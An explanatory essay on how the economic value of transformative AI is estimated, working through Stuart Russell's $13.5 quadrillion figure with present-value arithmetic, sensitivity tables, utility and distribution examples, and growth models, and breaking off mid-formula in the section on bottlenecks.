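# The economic value of transformative AI: how it is estimated, why the figures are fragile, and who would own the output

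## Four meanings of "economic value"

The economic value of transformative AI is an estimate, in money, of what the world would gain from machines able to do much or all of the work people now do. Published figures range from a small one-off gain in productivity to the $13.5 quadrillion ($13,500 trillion) that the computer scientist Stuart Russell has given for human-level AI. Some of that spread reflects disagreement about what machines will be able to do, but a good part of it comes from people using the same words for different things. "AI" can mean a capable office assistant or a system that outperforms a whole scientific field, and "value" can mean a country's output, its people's well-being, a firm's profit or its share price.

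### Three kinds of AI

Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that can do nearly all the work people can do, at their level or better. Researchers agree on this rough idea but differ on the exact definition. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), defines AGI as a system about as good as the median person at most cognitive tasks, and leaves progress in robotics out of its forecasts. The economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) uses a broader definition, in which AGI makes it feasible to do all economically valuable work with computing power.

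The difference between "most cognitive tasks" and "all valuable work" has a large effect on economic value. If an AI can design a house but cannot lay the bricks, builders still have to wait for bricklayers. Bricklaying is then a bottleneck, a task that nobody can yet automate and that limits how much total output can grow. Full automation means that no bottlenecks remain, because machines can do every economically useful job, including physical work.

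Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The term comes from Holden Karnofsky of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), who wanted a label based on effects. His *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) gives several ways to qualify. One is AI that could do, unaided, the jobs that earn more than half of the world's wages, at roughly what it costs to employ people. Another is AI that could do all the work human scientists do to develop a technology that itself causes such a transition. A system that was brilliant at designing experiments but useless at most other jobs could therefore be transformative without being human-level. Conversely, a human-level AI that cost $10,000 an hour to run would fail the first criterion, because it would be too expensive to replace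 almost anyone.

Economists do not always use "transformative AI" in Karnofsky's sense. In their introduction to *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek describe a 2025 conference whose speakers had to assume such a technology. One description of it was the "country of geniuses in a data center" imagined by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, which means millions of systems at or above the level of the brightest people in nearly every field, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a human. Forecasters often use a tenfold acceleration of economic growth as the test instead, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

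Amodei's geniuses are close to superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. For Genewein and colleagues, a superintelligence would reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who had ten years to work on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and it would do so perhaps ten times faster. Programs that are superhuman in only one domain, such as the Go-playing system AlphaGo, do not count.

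### A definition in dollars

For a few years, one definition of AGI was financial. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, says in its charter that AGI means "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In 2019 it agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI" technology to Microsoft, its main backer, on terms that would end Microsoft's commercial rights once OpenAI reached AGI. A great deal of money therefore depended on the definition, but the charter's wording is too loose to settle a contract dispute.

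In December 2024, the news site The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI by profit (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. In October 2025, the companies added a requirement that an independent expert panel verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025).

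Six months later they dropped the clause and replaced its test with calendar dates. Under the terms that Microsoft (2026) published on April 27, 2026, Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". In The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026), a person familiar with Microsoft's position said the company had given up exclusivity in return for certainty and no longer had to fear OpenAI triggering the clause.

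The $100 billion figure was an odd definition of machine ability. A company could earn that much from a popular product that falls well short of human ability. It could also build a true human-level system and never earn that much, if rivals had equally capable systems and competition pushed prices down to cost. The figure concerned profit, which is only one of the things people mean by the value of AI.

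### Output, welfare, profit and price

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a year. If a bakery pays $50 for an AI service that plans its deliveries, statisticians do not add that $50 separately, because the final product is the bread and its price already includes the $50. AI raises GDP in this case only if the bakery sells more, or better, bread.

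Korinek and McKelvey (2026) argue in *Measuring the AI Economy* that this is one reason AI barely shows in official figures. They estimate that US spending on AI computing rose from about $37 billion in 2023 to $219 billion in 2025, or more than 140 percent a year. But the price of AI answers at a fixed level of performance fell by about 94 percent a year, so a dollar bought roughly sixteen times as much after twelve months. Adjusting for this, with a smaller correction for model training, they find that AI output grew by more than 2,000 percent a year. The growth rate therefore depends heavily on the choice of price index. It is hard to believe that anyone got twenty times more use out of AI each year, and Korinek and McKelvey warn that the link between benchmark scores and economic value is uncertain.

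Free services raise a different problem, because they leave no transaction to record. Nakamura, Samuels and Soloveichik (2026), in *The Progression of “Free” Digital Content to AI*, treat free content as barter and value it at what it costs to provide. Including it raises their estimate of US growth between 2022 and 2025 by 0.22 percentage points a year. Their total covers television, web search and much else besides chatbots, and it measures what the content costs to provide rather than how much users benefit from it.

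Benefit is what economists call welfare, and the usual yardstick for buyers is consumer surplus: the most that someone would pay for a thing, minus what they do pay. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, measured it with an experiment. They asked about 1,900 American users of AI chatbots whether they would give up all such tools for one month in exchange for a sum of money, which the researchers drew at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The share of people who refused at each price traces out a demand curve, and the area under the curve is the average valuation, $124.50 a month. The rest is multiplication:

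$124.50 × 115.3 million users × 12 months ≈ $172 billion a year

Consumers worldwide paid an estimated $14.2 billion for the main companies' tools in 2025. That figure excludes sales to businesses, so it understates the companies' revenue, but it is still far below the $172 billion valuation. The valuation is uncertain, partly because it relies on hypothetical answers. The median user wanted only about $11.50 to give up the tools for a month. If every user had given that answer, the total would be about $16 billion, so most of the $172 billion comes from a minority who value the tools highly. The calculation also leaves out some value, because 12 percent of respondents refused even $500 and anything above that amount is not counted. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* put the estimate at $183 billion by July 2026. It rose because more people were using the tools;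 the average valuation had fallen slightly since March.

Consumer surplus is one part of welfare, which also includes what producers earn and what other people lose. An AI company's value capture is the part of the total that it keeps as profit. The company's market price is what investors will pay today for a claim on its future profits.

A hypothetical town shows how much these quantities can differ. One thousand families each pay a human tutor $2,000 a year, so GDP includes $2 million of tutoring. Then a company releases a free AI tutor that teaches just as well, and all 1,000 families switch to it. Another 3,000 families who could not afford a tutor also sign up, and each values the lessons at $300 a year. The company spends $20 per family on computing, or $80,000 in total, and earns $100,000 from optional extras that are worth exactly their price to the buyers. The tutors find no other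 work at first, but they value their free time at $600,000.

Measured GDP loses $2 million of tutoring and gains $100,000 of extras, so it falls by $1.9 million. Welfare goes the other way:

| Who | Change in welfare per year |
|---|---|
| Families who used to pay | +$2,000,000 |
| Families new to tutoring | +$900,000 |
| Tutors (lost pay, less the value of their free time) | −$1,400,000 |
| The company | +$20,000 |
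| Total | +$1,520,000 |

The company keeps a little over 1 percent of the gain. The fall in GDP is the least robust number here, because it depends on the families saving the money they no longer spend on tutoring and the tutors staying idle. If the families spend that money and the tutors earn it doing other work, GDP recovers and the town still has its free lessons. Statisticians could also treat the AI lessons as the old service at a price of zero, and inflation-adjusted GDP would then rise. Until the tutors find other work, they still lose income, and the total at the foot of the table does not show that loss.

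### Present value

The price an investor would pay for the company, which makes $20,000 a year, depends on how much less a dollar next year is worth than a dollar now.

Someone who can earn 5 percent a year needs only $61.39 today to have $100 in ten years, because $61.39 × 1.05¹⁰ = $100. So $61.39 is the present value of a $100 payment due in ten years, and 5 percent is the discount rate, the yearly percentage used to mark down future income. People use a higher rate when the income is risky or when they could earn more elsewhere. At 10 percent the same payment is worth $38.55 today, and at 2 percent it is worth $82.03.

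Now suppose the income never ends: $100 every year, starting a year from now. Adding up infinitely many marked-down payments sounds laborious, but there is a shortcut. Call the yearly income C, the discount rate r and the present value V:

V = C/(1+r) + C/(1+r)² + C/(1+r)³ + …

Multiply both sides by (1+r). Every payment moves one year closer, so the right-hand side becomes C plus the original series:

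V(1+r) = C + V, and so V = C/r

The present value of a constant yearly income that starts next year and continues for ever is the yearly amount divided by the discount rate. At 5 percent, $100 a year is worth $2,000, because $2,000 in an account paying 5 percent yields $100 a year without running down. If the income starts ten years later, its present value falls to $1,228.

By this formula the tutoring company is worth $800,000 at a discount rate of 2.5 percent, $400,000 at 5 percent and $200,000 at 10 percent, even though the tutor and its pupils are the same in each case. A *net* present value also subtracts the costs. If the company had to spend $300,000 up front to build the tutor, the project's net present value would be $100,000 at 5 percent and minus $100,000 at 10 percent.

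The same formula works for any yearly stream, which is how the four meanings get mixed up. An extra $1 trillion of world output every year has a present value of $20 trillion at 5 percent, but a company could sell for that sum only if it kept all of the output as profit. Russell's figure is a present value of extra output, whereas a company valuation, such as the $852 billion that The Irish Times gave for OpenAI in April 2026, is based on expected future profit.

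### Who gets the income, and who decides

Leaving taxes aside, every dollar of output is also somebody's income. The labour share is the part of total income that goes to workers, and the capital share is the part that goes to the owners of machines, land, buildings, software and firms. If a factory produces $100 of output and pays $60 in wages, the labour share is 60 percent and the capital share is 40 percent.

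A falling labour share need not mean falling wages. If new machines triple the factory's output from $100 to $300 and wages rise from $60 to $75, the labour share falls to 25 percent even though workers earn a quarter more. If output had stayed at $100 and wages had fallen to $25, the share would also be 25 percent, but workers would have lost more than half their pay. The labour share is therefore a poor guide to workers' living standards, but it does show how much of an economy's output reaches people through their jobs and how much reaches them only if they own something.

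Owning an asset is also different from controlling it. Ownership is the right to the asset's income, and control is the power to decide what the asset does. A retired teacher whose pension fund holds shares in an AI company owns a small share of its profits but has no say in which models it releases. The company's chief executive may own very little of it and still decide which models to release. A government can gain a good deal of control through regulation without owning any shares.

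OpenAI and Microsoft were a large-scale example of the same split. In October 2025 Microsoft held about 27 percent of OpenAI's for-profit company, a stake worth about $135 billion. Yet under that month's agreement, OpenAI could end Microsoft's exclusive rights by declaring AGI, subject to the panel's check.

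## The $13.5 quadrillion estimate, premise by premise

Stuart Russell, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard textbook on AI, reached his $13.5 quadrillion with one subtraction and one division. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, leaves aside the more exotic things AI might bring, such as much longer lives or faster-than-light travel. He asks what it would be worth to raise everyone on Earth, sustainably, to a standard of living that people in a rich country would call respectable. He sets "respectable", somewhat arbitrarily by his own account, at the 88th percentile in the United States, the level that 88 of every 100 Americans fall below. World GDP would then rise from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year:

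$750 trillion − $76 trillion = $674 trillion of extra output a year

$674 trillion ÷ 0.05 = $13,480 trillion ≈ $13.5 quadrillion

The second line applies the formula for a perpetual income, C/r, with a discount rate of 5 percent. The world had about 7.5 billion people when its economy was that size, so the estimate describes a rise in output per person, counting children, from roughly $10,000 to roughly $100,000.

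The estimate assumes that AI would make goods and services far cheaper. In *How Not to Destroy the World with Artificial Intelligence*, a set of lecture slides, Russell compares two trips to Australia. In 1800 the journey cost $1 billion and took ten years, and the traveller probably died. In 2020 it cost $1,000 and took a day. He suggests that general-purpose AI could cut the cost of building houses, running schools and training surgeons in the same way. It would do this by using existing technology more effectively and on a larger scale, without needing revolutionary inventions. World GDP per person has risen tenfold before, but that took 190 years, from 1820 to 2010, at an average of 1.2 percent a year.

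Russell's AI also has robot bodies that can build bridges and cook dinner for a hundred guests, so it is closer to full automation than to the AGI that Genewein and colleagues define by cognitive tasks alone.

Written out in full, the estimate needs these premises:

- AI can raise world output to $750 trillion a year.
- It does so immediately and with certainty.
- Without AI, output would stay at $76 trillion for ever, and with AI it would stay at $750 trillion for ever.
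- The extra output costs nothing to bring about.
- People mark down future income by 5 percent a year, however rich they become.
- An extra dollar counts the same whoever receives it.

### The published variants

Russell also relaxes the premise that the technology arrives all at once. He values it at $9.4 quadrillion with a ten-year phase-in and $6.8 quadrillion with a twenty-year one. He does not state the path output follows, but steady percentage growth reproduces both figures. Output would have to grow by 25.7 percent a year to rise from $76 trillion to $750 trillion in ten years, or by 12.1 percent a year to do so in twenty. Weighting the gain t years from now by 0.95^t and adding up the gains gives $9.38 quadrillion and $6.81 quadrillion. A straight-line rise would give $10.3 quadrillion and $8.2 quadrillion, so he probably did not use one.

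The weight of 0.95^t differs slightly from the usual 1/1.05^t, which would put the ten-year figure at about $10.0 quadrillion. The same shortcut appears in *Quantifying fault tolerant simulation of strongly correlated systems using the Fermi-Hubbard model* (2024), a quantum computing paper with an aside on the returns to science. Both versions value a perpetual income at 20 times the yearly sum if payments start immediately under the shortcut and a year later under the usual rule.

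The estimate has gradually risen since. In July 2023, Russell (2023), in *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, told a US Senate subcommittee that the net present value was about $14 quadrillion. In his spoken opening statement, also published in *AI Regulation*, he said it was "at least" that much. A year later, Russell (2024), in *AI*, a short talk to safety researchers, gave a "minimum cash value" of around $15 quadrillion and added that the true value was "probably far in excess of that".

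He gives no new arithmetic for the $15 quadrillion. A larger starting figure for world output would explain it. World output was $86.2 trillion in 2020, according to the International Monetary Fund's *Statistical Appendix* (2026). The same proportional rise from there adds $764 trillion a year, which is worth $15.3 quadrillion at 5 percent. He could also have reached $15 quadrillion by dividing $750 trillion by 0.05 without subtracting the $76 trillion. "Cash value" is also a loose name for a measure of output.

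"Net" is also imprecise, because Russell subtracts no costs. Producing $750 trillion a year would require many more factories, robots, power stations and houses. If each extra dollar of yearly output needs $3 of equipment and buildings, roughly the ratio in today's economies, the extra $674 trillion would require about $2 quadrillion of construction. If 5 percent of that wore out every year, replacing it would cost $101 trillion a year, with a present value of another $2 quadrillion. Together these costs take about 30 percent off the total, without counting energy, research or the environmental protection that "sustainable" implies. AI might make construction much cheaper, but some inputs will not get cheaper. Russell told the Senate that AI cannot create more land or raw materials, though it can help people use them more efficiently.

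### Changing one assumption at a time

Each row below changes a single assumption in the original calculation and leaves everything else alone.

| Change | Present value ($ quadrillion) |
|---|---|
| None | 13.5 |
| Discount rate of 3 percent | 22.5 |
| Discount rate of 7 percent | 9.6 |
| Discount rate of 10 percent | 6.7 |
| The gain grows by 2 percent a year | 22.5 |
| The gain grows by 4 percent a year | 67.4 |
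| Nothing happens for 10 years | 8.3 |
| Nothing happens for 20 years | 5.1 |
| Nothing happens for 50 years | 1.2 |
| The world would have reached $750 trillion anyway, growing 3 percent a year | 11.6 |
| The target is half as high ($375 trillion) | 6.0 |
| The chance of success is 50 percent | 6.7 |

**The discount rate** is 5 percent, a conventional choice. *Quantifying fault tolerant simulation of strongly correlated systems using the Fermi-Hubbard model* says that governments commonly use this rate to value projects, and that it has exceeded the yield on ten-year US government bonds for nearly all of the past twenty years. Investors in AI companies ask for far more. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (2026) calculates how much OpenAI and Anthropic must sell to justify their valuations, using 15 percent in its reference calculation and 10 percent as an alternative.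 At 15 percent, the extra $674 trillion a year would be worth $4.5 quadrillion. Part of that higher rate compensates investors for the risk that a particular company loses to its rivals, which would matter much less to the world as a whole.

The estimate also depends on whether the discount rate includes inflation. Russell holds the annual gain at $674 trillion forever, which makes sense if those are dollars of constant buying power. The discount rate should then exclude inflation. If his 5 percent includes 2 percent inflation, the right rate is about 3 percent and the estimate becomes $22.5 quadrillion.

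**Growth.** The original calculation stops the economy at $750 trillion. If the gain keeps growing, the series from the previous section needs one change. Let the first year's gain be C, growing at a yearly rate g:

V = C/(1+r) + C(1+g)/(1+r)² + C(1+g)²/(1+r)³ + …

Each term is the one before it multiplied by (1+g)/(1+r). Multiplying the whole series by (1+r)/(1+g) therefore gives back the same series with one extra term, C/(1+g), at the front:

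V(1+r)/(1+g) = C/(1+g) + V, and so V = C/(r − g)

The result depends on the gap between the discount rate and the growth rate. With the discount rate r at 5 percent, growth of 2 percent gives the same answer as no growth and a 3 percent discount rate. Growth of 4 percent gives $67.4 quadrillion, growth of 4.9 percent gives $674 quadrillion, and the value rises without limit as growth approaches 5 percent. If growth equals or exceeds the discount rate, each year adds at least as much present value as the year before, so the total is infinite.

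The closer the growth rate gets to the discount rate, the more of the value lies in the distant future. Income more than a century away makes up less than 1 percent of the $13.5 quadrillion in the original calculation, but 38 percent of the total with 4 percent growth. Defending the $67 quadrillion figure therefore means making a claim about the economy of the 2200s, and it is hard to see what evidence could support one.

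**Delay.** At a 5 percent discount rate, a sum that arrives in fifty years loses 91 percent of its present value. Delaying the tenfold rise by that long would therefore cut Russell's estimate to $1.2 quadrillion, even if his other premises hold. Estimates of how soon the rise might come vary widely. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) reports forecasts that AI will add from 0.1 to 30 percentage points to annual growth over the next decade. If the world economy would otherwise grow at 3 percent, the high forecast would take it from $76 trillion to $750 trillion in eight years. Under the low forecast, that would take 75 years, about two years less than with no AI.

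**The baseline.** The original calculation oddly assumes that the world economy would never grow again without human-level AI. The IMF expects world growth of 3.1 percent in 2026 and the same in 2031. At 3 percent, output would reach $750 trillion in about 77 years even without it. On this baseline, AI only brings that output forward, so the gain in year t is $750 trillion minus $76 trillion × 1.03^t, falling to zero when the two paths meet. The present value of these gains is $11.6 quadrillion, only 14 percent below the original estimate, because discounting had already made gains in the later decades nearly worthless.

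The estimate would rise to $33.7 quadrillion if AI multiplied output straight away and the economies with and without AI both then grew at 3 percent, because the gap between them would also grow at 3 percent. Allowing for normal growth can therefore lower the estimate if AI only brings forward a level of output that the world was heading for anyway. It can more than double the estimate if AI raises output along the whole growth path.

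The alternative to advanced AI might also be a different kind of AI. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a study for the US research organisation RAND, compares a world of autonomous AI with one in which AI only assists human workers. Forgoing autonomous AI through 2045 would cost between 1.2 and 2.8 times existing annual GDP, depending on attitudes to risk. Russell's figure is 177 times the annual GDP he starts from. The figures are compatible because Sytsma counts only to 2045 and assumes people would still have useful AI tools, whereas Russell counts forever and assumes nothing would replace advanced AI.

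**The probability of success.** RAND calls its results an upper bound because it assumes that advanced AI will be safe and successfully deployed, which nobody has yet shown to be possible. The simplest correction is to multiply the estimate by the probability of success, which reduces $13.5 quadrillion to $6.75 quadrillion at 50 percent and $1.35 quadrillion at 10 percent. *The Windfall Clause* (2019), a proposal that AI companies promise to give away part of any extreme profits, adjusts the cost of such a promise in the same way. It discounts the future payment at 10 percent a year to get $64.9 billion, then takes off 99 percent for the chance that the profits never appear, which leaves $649 million.

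Using a high discount rate and a low probability together can count the same risk twice. The one-time risk that AI fails belongs in the probability, while dangers that recur every year belong in the rate. If there were a 2 percent chance each year of permanently losing the gains, through war or a technical disaster, the effective discount rate would be about 7 percent and the estimate would be $9.6 quadrillion.

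**The target.** There is no particular economic reason to choose the 88th percentile. Halving the target to $375 trillion, about $50,000 per person, cuts the estimate by more than half, because the world's existing $76 trillion is subtracted in both cases.

Updating the calculation to 2026 gives different results depending on whether the target is a fixed level of output or a multiple of current output. Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), which charts the IMF's October forecasts, puts world GDP above $128 trillion this year. If the target is fixed at $750 trillion, the remaining gain is $622 trillion a year and the estimate falls to $12.4 quadrillion. If output instead rises almost tenfold from today's level, as in the original calculation, the gain is $1,135 trillion a year and the estimate rises to $22.7 quadrillion. Part of the increase over the original $13.5 quadrillion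 is only inflation.

A clearer target might be the current output per person of the United States. Voronoi puts the US economy at $32.64 trillion, or about $96,000 for each of roughly 340 million people. Matching that for all 8.3 billion people on Earth would take almost $800 trillion of output a year. Because the goal is a standard of living, current world output should be adjusted for lower prices in poor countries, and the IMF's figure on that basis is $222.8 trillion. The gain is then about $574 trillion a year, with a present value of $11.5 quadrillion. This is fairly close to Russell's $13.5 quadrillion, although the method is almost completely different.

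The estimate holds up much worse when several assumptions change at once. With half the target, a start in twenty years, a 7 percent discount rate and a 50 percent chance of success, the present value is $0.55 quadrillion. With the full target reached immediately, a 3 percent rate and a gain that grows by 2 percent a year, it is $67 quadrillion. Reasonable people could hold either set of assumptions, and the results differ by a factor of about 120.

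### A discount rate for a tenfold boom

All these recalculations still use a constant discount rate forever, which is the least defensible premise in the estimate. Economists usually discount future income because people expect to be richer later and to need each extra dollar less. A technology that multiplied incomes by ten would therefore change the discount rate.

Economists usually express this with the Ramsey rule, named after Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge mathematician who studied in the 1920s how much a nation should save:

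discount rate = impatience + curvature × growth

Impatience is the rate at which people mark down future well-being merely because it comes later. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) justifies impatience on the grounds that humanity might die out before the future arrives and that limited foresight makes it unwise to rely on distant benefits. It derives different rates from different views of the future, including 0.05 percent and 1.4 percent a year.

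Curvature measures how fast an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. When someone's spending doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much to them if curvature is 1, and a quarter as much if curvature is 2, because its value then falls with the square of spending. Growth in the formula means growth in consumption per person.

With impatience of 1 percent, curvature of 2 and an ordinary growth rate of 2 percent, the rule gives a discount rate of 1 + 2 × 2 = 5 percent, the rate in the original estimate. But a tenfold rise in ten years means growth of 25.9 percent a year, and the rule then gives 1 + 2 × 25.9, or about 53 percent. The formula is an approximation for small changes, and the exact version, 1.01 × 1.259² − 1, gives 60 percent. Other plausible settings also produce a high rate. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which models economic growth alongside the risk of human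 extinction, assumes a 3 percent discount rate, a curvature of 1.5 and growth of 30 percent a year after transformative AI. If its 3 percent stands for impatience, the rule gives 48 percent.

At 5 percent, $100 due in ten years is worth $61.39 now. For people who will be ten times richer by then, and whose curvature is 2, it is worth $1 before adjusting for impatience and about 91 cents after. Once the boom ends and incomes settle at their new level, the growth term in the formula is zero and the discount rate falls back to 1 percent. A single rate of 5 percent is therefore far too low during the boom and too high after it. People who expected such a boom would also want to borrow against it now, so some economists look for signs of that expectation in interest rates.

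A better discount rate will not fix another problem. The Ramsey rule values one extra dollar, given the path the economy is already on. That works for a small change like a new bridge, which leaves the rest of the economy roughly as it was, but the $674 trillion would itself change the path. The first extra dollar would go to people as poor as people are now, and the last to people almost ten times richer.

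The original calculation values every dollar as if it were the first, which gives $674 trillion a year. Valuing every dollar as if it were the last, with a curvature of 2, gives $6.9 trillion a year, about one hundredth as much. The true value lies between the two, and finding it requires directly comparing people's well-being before and after.

### What the extra money is worth to people

Economists write well-being as a utility function, a formula that turns a person's consumption into a number. A function with a curvature of 2 is u = −1/c, where c is consumption measured as a multiple of today's average. The values are negative, but only the differences between them matter. Today's average person has c = 1 and a utility of −1. Doubling consumption raises utility to −0.5, and a tenfold increase raises it to −0.1, but utility stays below zero however large consumption becomes.

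The most anyone could gain, even from unlimited consumption, is therefore 1. The first doubling provides half of that, and the tenfold rise provides 90 percent. Going from ten times to a hundred times today's consumption adds only another 9 percent, although the gain in dollars is ten times that of the tenfold rise.

The same function can turn the $674 trillion back into money. Shared equally, and with no growth otherwise, it raises well-being by as much as $68 trillion would if every dollar of that were as useful as an extra dollar is today. The answer depends heavily on the curvature:

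| Curvature | Yearly gain, in dollars as useful as today's | Share of the gain from unlimited consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (every dollar counts the same) | $674 trillion | No ceiling |
| 1 | $174 trillion | No ceiling |
| 1.5 | $104 trillion | 68 percent |
| 2 | $68 trillion | 90 percent |

The $68 trillion yearly gain should be discounted only for impatience, not at the full 5 percent. Four of those five points allowed for people growing richer, which the utility function already accounts for. The gain's present value is $6.8 quadrillion at 1 percent and $2.3 quadrillion at 3 percent. The curved utility function makes the yearly gain much smaller, but the lower discount rate gives future gains more weight, so the present value falls by less than it appears to from the table.

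An optimist can fairly object that this treats the future as more of the same. A tenth car adds little to anyone's life, but a cure for dementia might add a great deal, and a function fitted to ordinary spending may be useless for valuing goods that do not yet exist. The objection does not justify this estimate, though, because Russell excluded new inventions so that his figure would rest on things money already buys in rich countries. If the largest benefits are new medicines or longer lives, they need their own valuation, and a multiple of GDP is a poor substitute.

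### Who receives the money

The $750 trillion in the estimate's opening subtraction is based on a scenario in which everyone on Earth reaches the same standard of living, so it involves an assumption about distribution as well as total output. In the slides, Russell suggests that once AI has done its work, fighting over wealth will make as little sense as two readers arguing over who has more copies of a digital newspaper. He is more guarded in the 2022 essay, warning that companies, elites or countries might try to hoard the technology and its benefits. He also warns that land, which can't be copied like a digital newspaper, would become relatively more expensive, as would human attention and perhaps raw materials.

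An extra $674 trillion a year has a present value of $13.5 quadrillion at a 5 percent discount rate, whether everyone shares it or only a few people do.

Well-being depends on how the extra output is divided. In a village of 100 people who each consume 1 unit a year, utilities add up to −100 if u = −1/c. If AI then produces 900 extra units a year, total consumption rises tenfold. The table shows the result of four ways of dividing the extra units.

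| Who gets the 900 extra units | Gain in total utility | Compared with equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone equally | 90.0 | 100 percent |
| Ten people | 9.9 | 11 percent |
| One person | 1.0 | 1 percent |
| One person, who gives 1 unit to each of the other 99 | 50.5 | 56 percent |

When one villager keeps the whole windfall, 99 percent of the benefit disappears, although total output is unchanged. In the last row, the owner hands over 99 of the 900 units, or 11 percent of the windfall, and the village recovers more than half of the benefit that equal shares would bring. Under this utility function, a modest transfer affects the total benefit far more than the precise size of the windfall does.

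Adding up everyone's utility with equal weight is a moral choice, and a less curved utility function would make the contrast less extreme. The example also assumes that the people left out gain nothing, but they might gain a good deal if AI made food, medicine and teaching affordable for everyone. That possibility is the strongest argument for the newspaper comparison. AI would help them less with housing if its owners spent their new income on land.

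Some of the scenario's benefit would come from equal sharing alone, without AI. With u = −1/c, somebody whose income rises from $1,000 a year to $100,000 gains 99 times as much utility as somebody who starts at $50,000 and reaches the same level. But 91 percent of the poorer person's gain comes from the rise to $10,000, which was about the average output per person in the $76 trillion world. Dividing that output equally would have brought them to that level, although doing so might well have shrunk the total. So a large part of the scenario's appeal comes from its distribution, and Russell doesn't explain how that would come about.

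### A rough size for a prize

The estimate is still useful for Russell's main purpose, which is to show why so much money is being invested in human-level AI. For that, only the order of magnitude matters. The pessimistic combination of assumptions above still gave $0.55 quadrillion, which is more than four years of the world's present output and 550 times the $1 trillion that he said companies were talking of investing in a future generation of data centres. A government deciding whether to take the prospect seriously, or to spend a few billion dollars on making a good outcome more likely, would make the same decision at $0.5 quadrillion as at $50 quadrillion.

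The estimate can't answer finer questions, such as the cost of waiting one more year. The formula puts that cost at $642 trillion, more than eight times the yearly output the calculation starts from. With a curvature of 2, the loss is about nine-tenths of one year's output if everyone shares the gains equally, and about 1 percent of it if one person in every hundred receives all the gains.

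## Estimates from wages and from growth models

Russell starts from a standard of living and asks how much output would supply it. A simpler method starts from the work people already do and asks what employers pay for it. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, put the world's total pay at about $50 trillion a year. If machines took over all of that work and nothing else changed, the formula for a perpetual income would give

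$50 trillion ÷ 0.05 = $1,000 trillion = $1 quadrillion

That is about one-thirteenth of Russell's figure. The method uses a quantity that statisticians already measure, so it doesn't require a guess about how rich the world could become.

The $1 quadrillion estimate is too high in some respects. It leaves out the cost of running the machines. If each dollar of wages saved required 30 cents of chips, electricity and repairs, the net saving would be $35 trillion a year and its present value $0.7 quadrillion. Also, a lot of the world's pay goes to people who cook, drive, nurse and build, and software cannot replace them without robots.

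A saving for employers can also be larger than the gain to the world. If machines do exactly the work that people did, and the people then do nothing, the world produces no more than before. The $50 trillion only moves from workers to the owners of the machines, or to customers through lower prices. The world gains the workers' free time, minus the cost of the machines. If people valued their free time at 40 percent of their pay, it would be worth $20 trillion a year. Subtracting $15 trillion for the machines leaves $5 trillion a year, which has a present value of only $0.1 quadrillion.

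The omissions that make the estimate too low are probably larger. Pay rises over time, and if it grew by 2 percent a year, the same calculation would give $1.67 quadrillion. Displaced workers might find other useful things to do. Most importantly, machines could do more work than people do now. The wage-bill method assumes the world's workforce stays at its present size, and growth models drop that assumption.

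### Workers that can be copied

A growth model is a set of equations for how much an economy produces with its workers, equipment and technology, and how quickly those inputs grow. Sytsma uses a common one in his RAND study:

output = K^0.35 × (A × L)^0.65

K is the stock of buildings and equipment, L is the number of workers and A is the level of technology. If firms double K and change nothing else, output rises by 27 percent, because 2^0.35 is 1.27. Doubling K again costs twice as much and raises output by another 27 percent. Investment alone therefore has diminishing returns, and it has never kept an economy growing for long. But if K and L both double, output doubles.

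Firms cannot double the number of people, but they can double the number of AI workers by buying more computers and running more copies. They can then spend the added output on more AI workers, who produce still more output, so the diminishing returns disappear.

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of growth theory that they revised in 2025, begin with the extreme case in which a machine can replace a person at everything. Let A now stand for the amount of machinery that one unit of machinery can produce in a year. If an economy reinvests a share s of its output, and a fraction d of its machines wear out each year, then once machines do nearly all the work

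growth rate = s × A − d

Today's economies have roughly $3 of equipment and buildings for each dollar of yearly output, so A, the yearly output per dollar of capital, is about one-third. If a quarter of output is reinvested and 5 percent of capital wears out each year, growth is 3.3 percent a year. If a machine could produce its own equivalent in a year, growth would be 20 percent, and if it could produce two, growth would be 45 percent. Copying workers therefore leads to explosive growth only if the copies are productive enough compared with what they cost to build. Trammell and Korinek allow that they might not be, but point out that investors would have a strong incentive to improve the machines. If A keeps rising, the growth rate rises too.

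The usual objection is that machines cannot make more land. Trammell and Korinek add a fixed input that earns a constant share of income, and growth then settles at the growth rate of technology divided by that share. If technology improves by 1 percent a year and land earns 5 percent of income, the economy grows by 20 percent a year. If land earned 20 percent, growth would be 5 percent. If nothing could substitute for land, growth would eventually stop, but Trammell and Korinek think such a strict limit is unlikely to matter in the foreseeable future. Natural resources earn less than 5 percent of income today, and people use less than one five-thousandth as much energy as sunlight delivers.

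The effect on growth is less certain if AI does research but not production. Growth might accelerate if thousands of AI systems can usefully do research in parallel, or it might stay modest if research has steps that nobody can speed up.

### Bottlenecks and the substitution parameter

These results assume that machines can do every task. For a long time they may be able to do only most tasks, and the outcome would then depend on how essential the remaining tasks are to the economy.

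Take an economy with 100 equally important tasks. Write x for the amount done of each task, and combine them like this:

output = (average of x^ρ)^(1/ρ)

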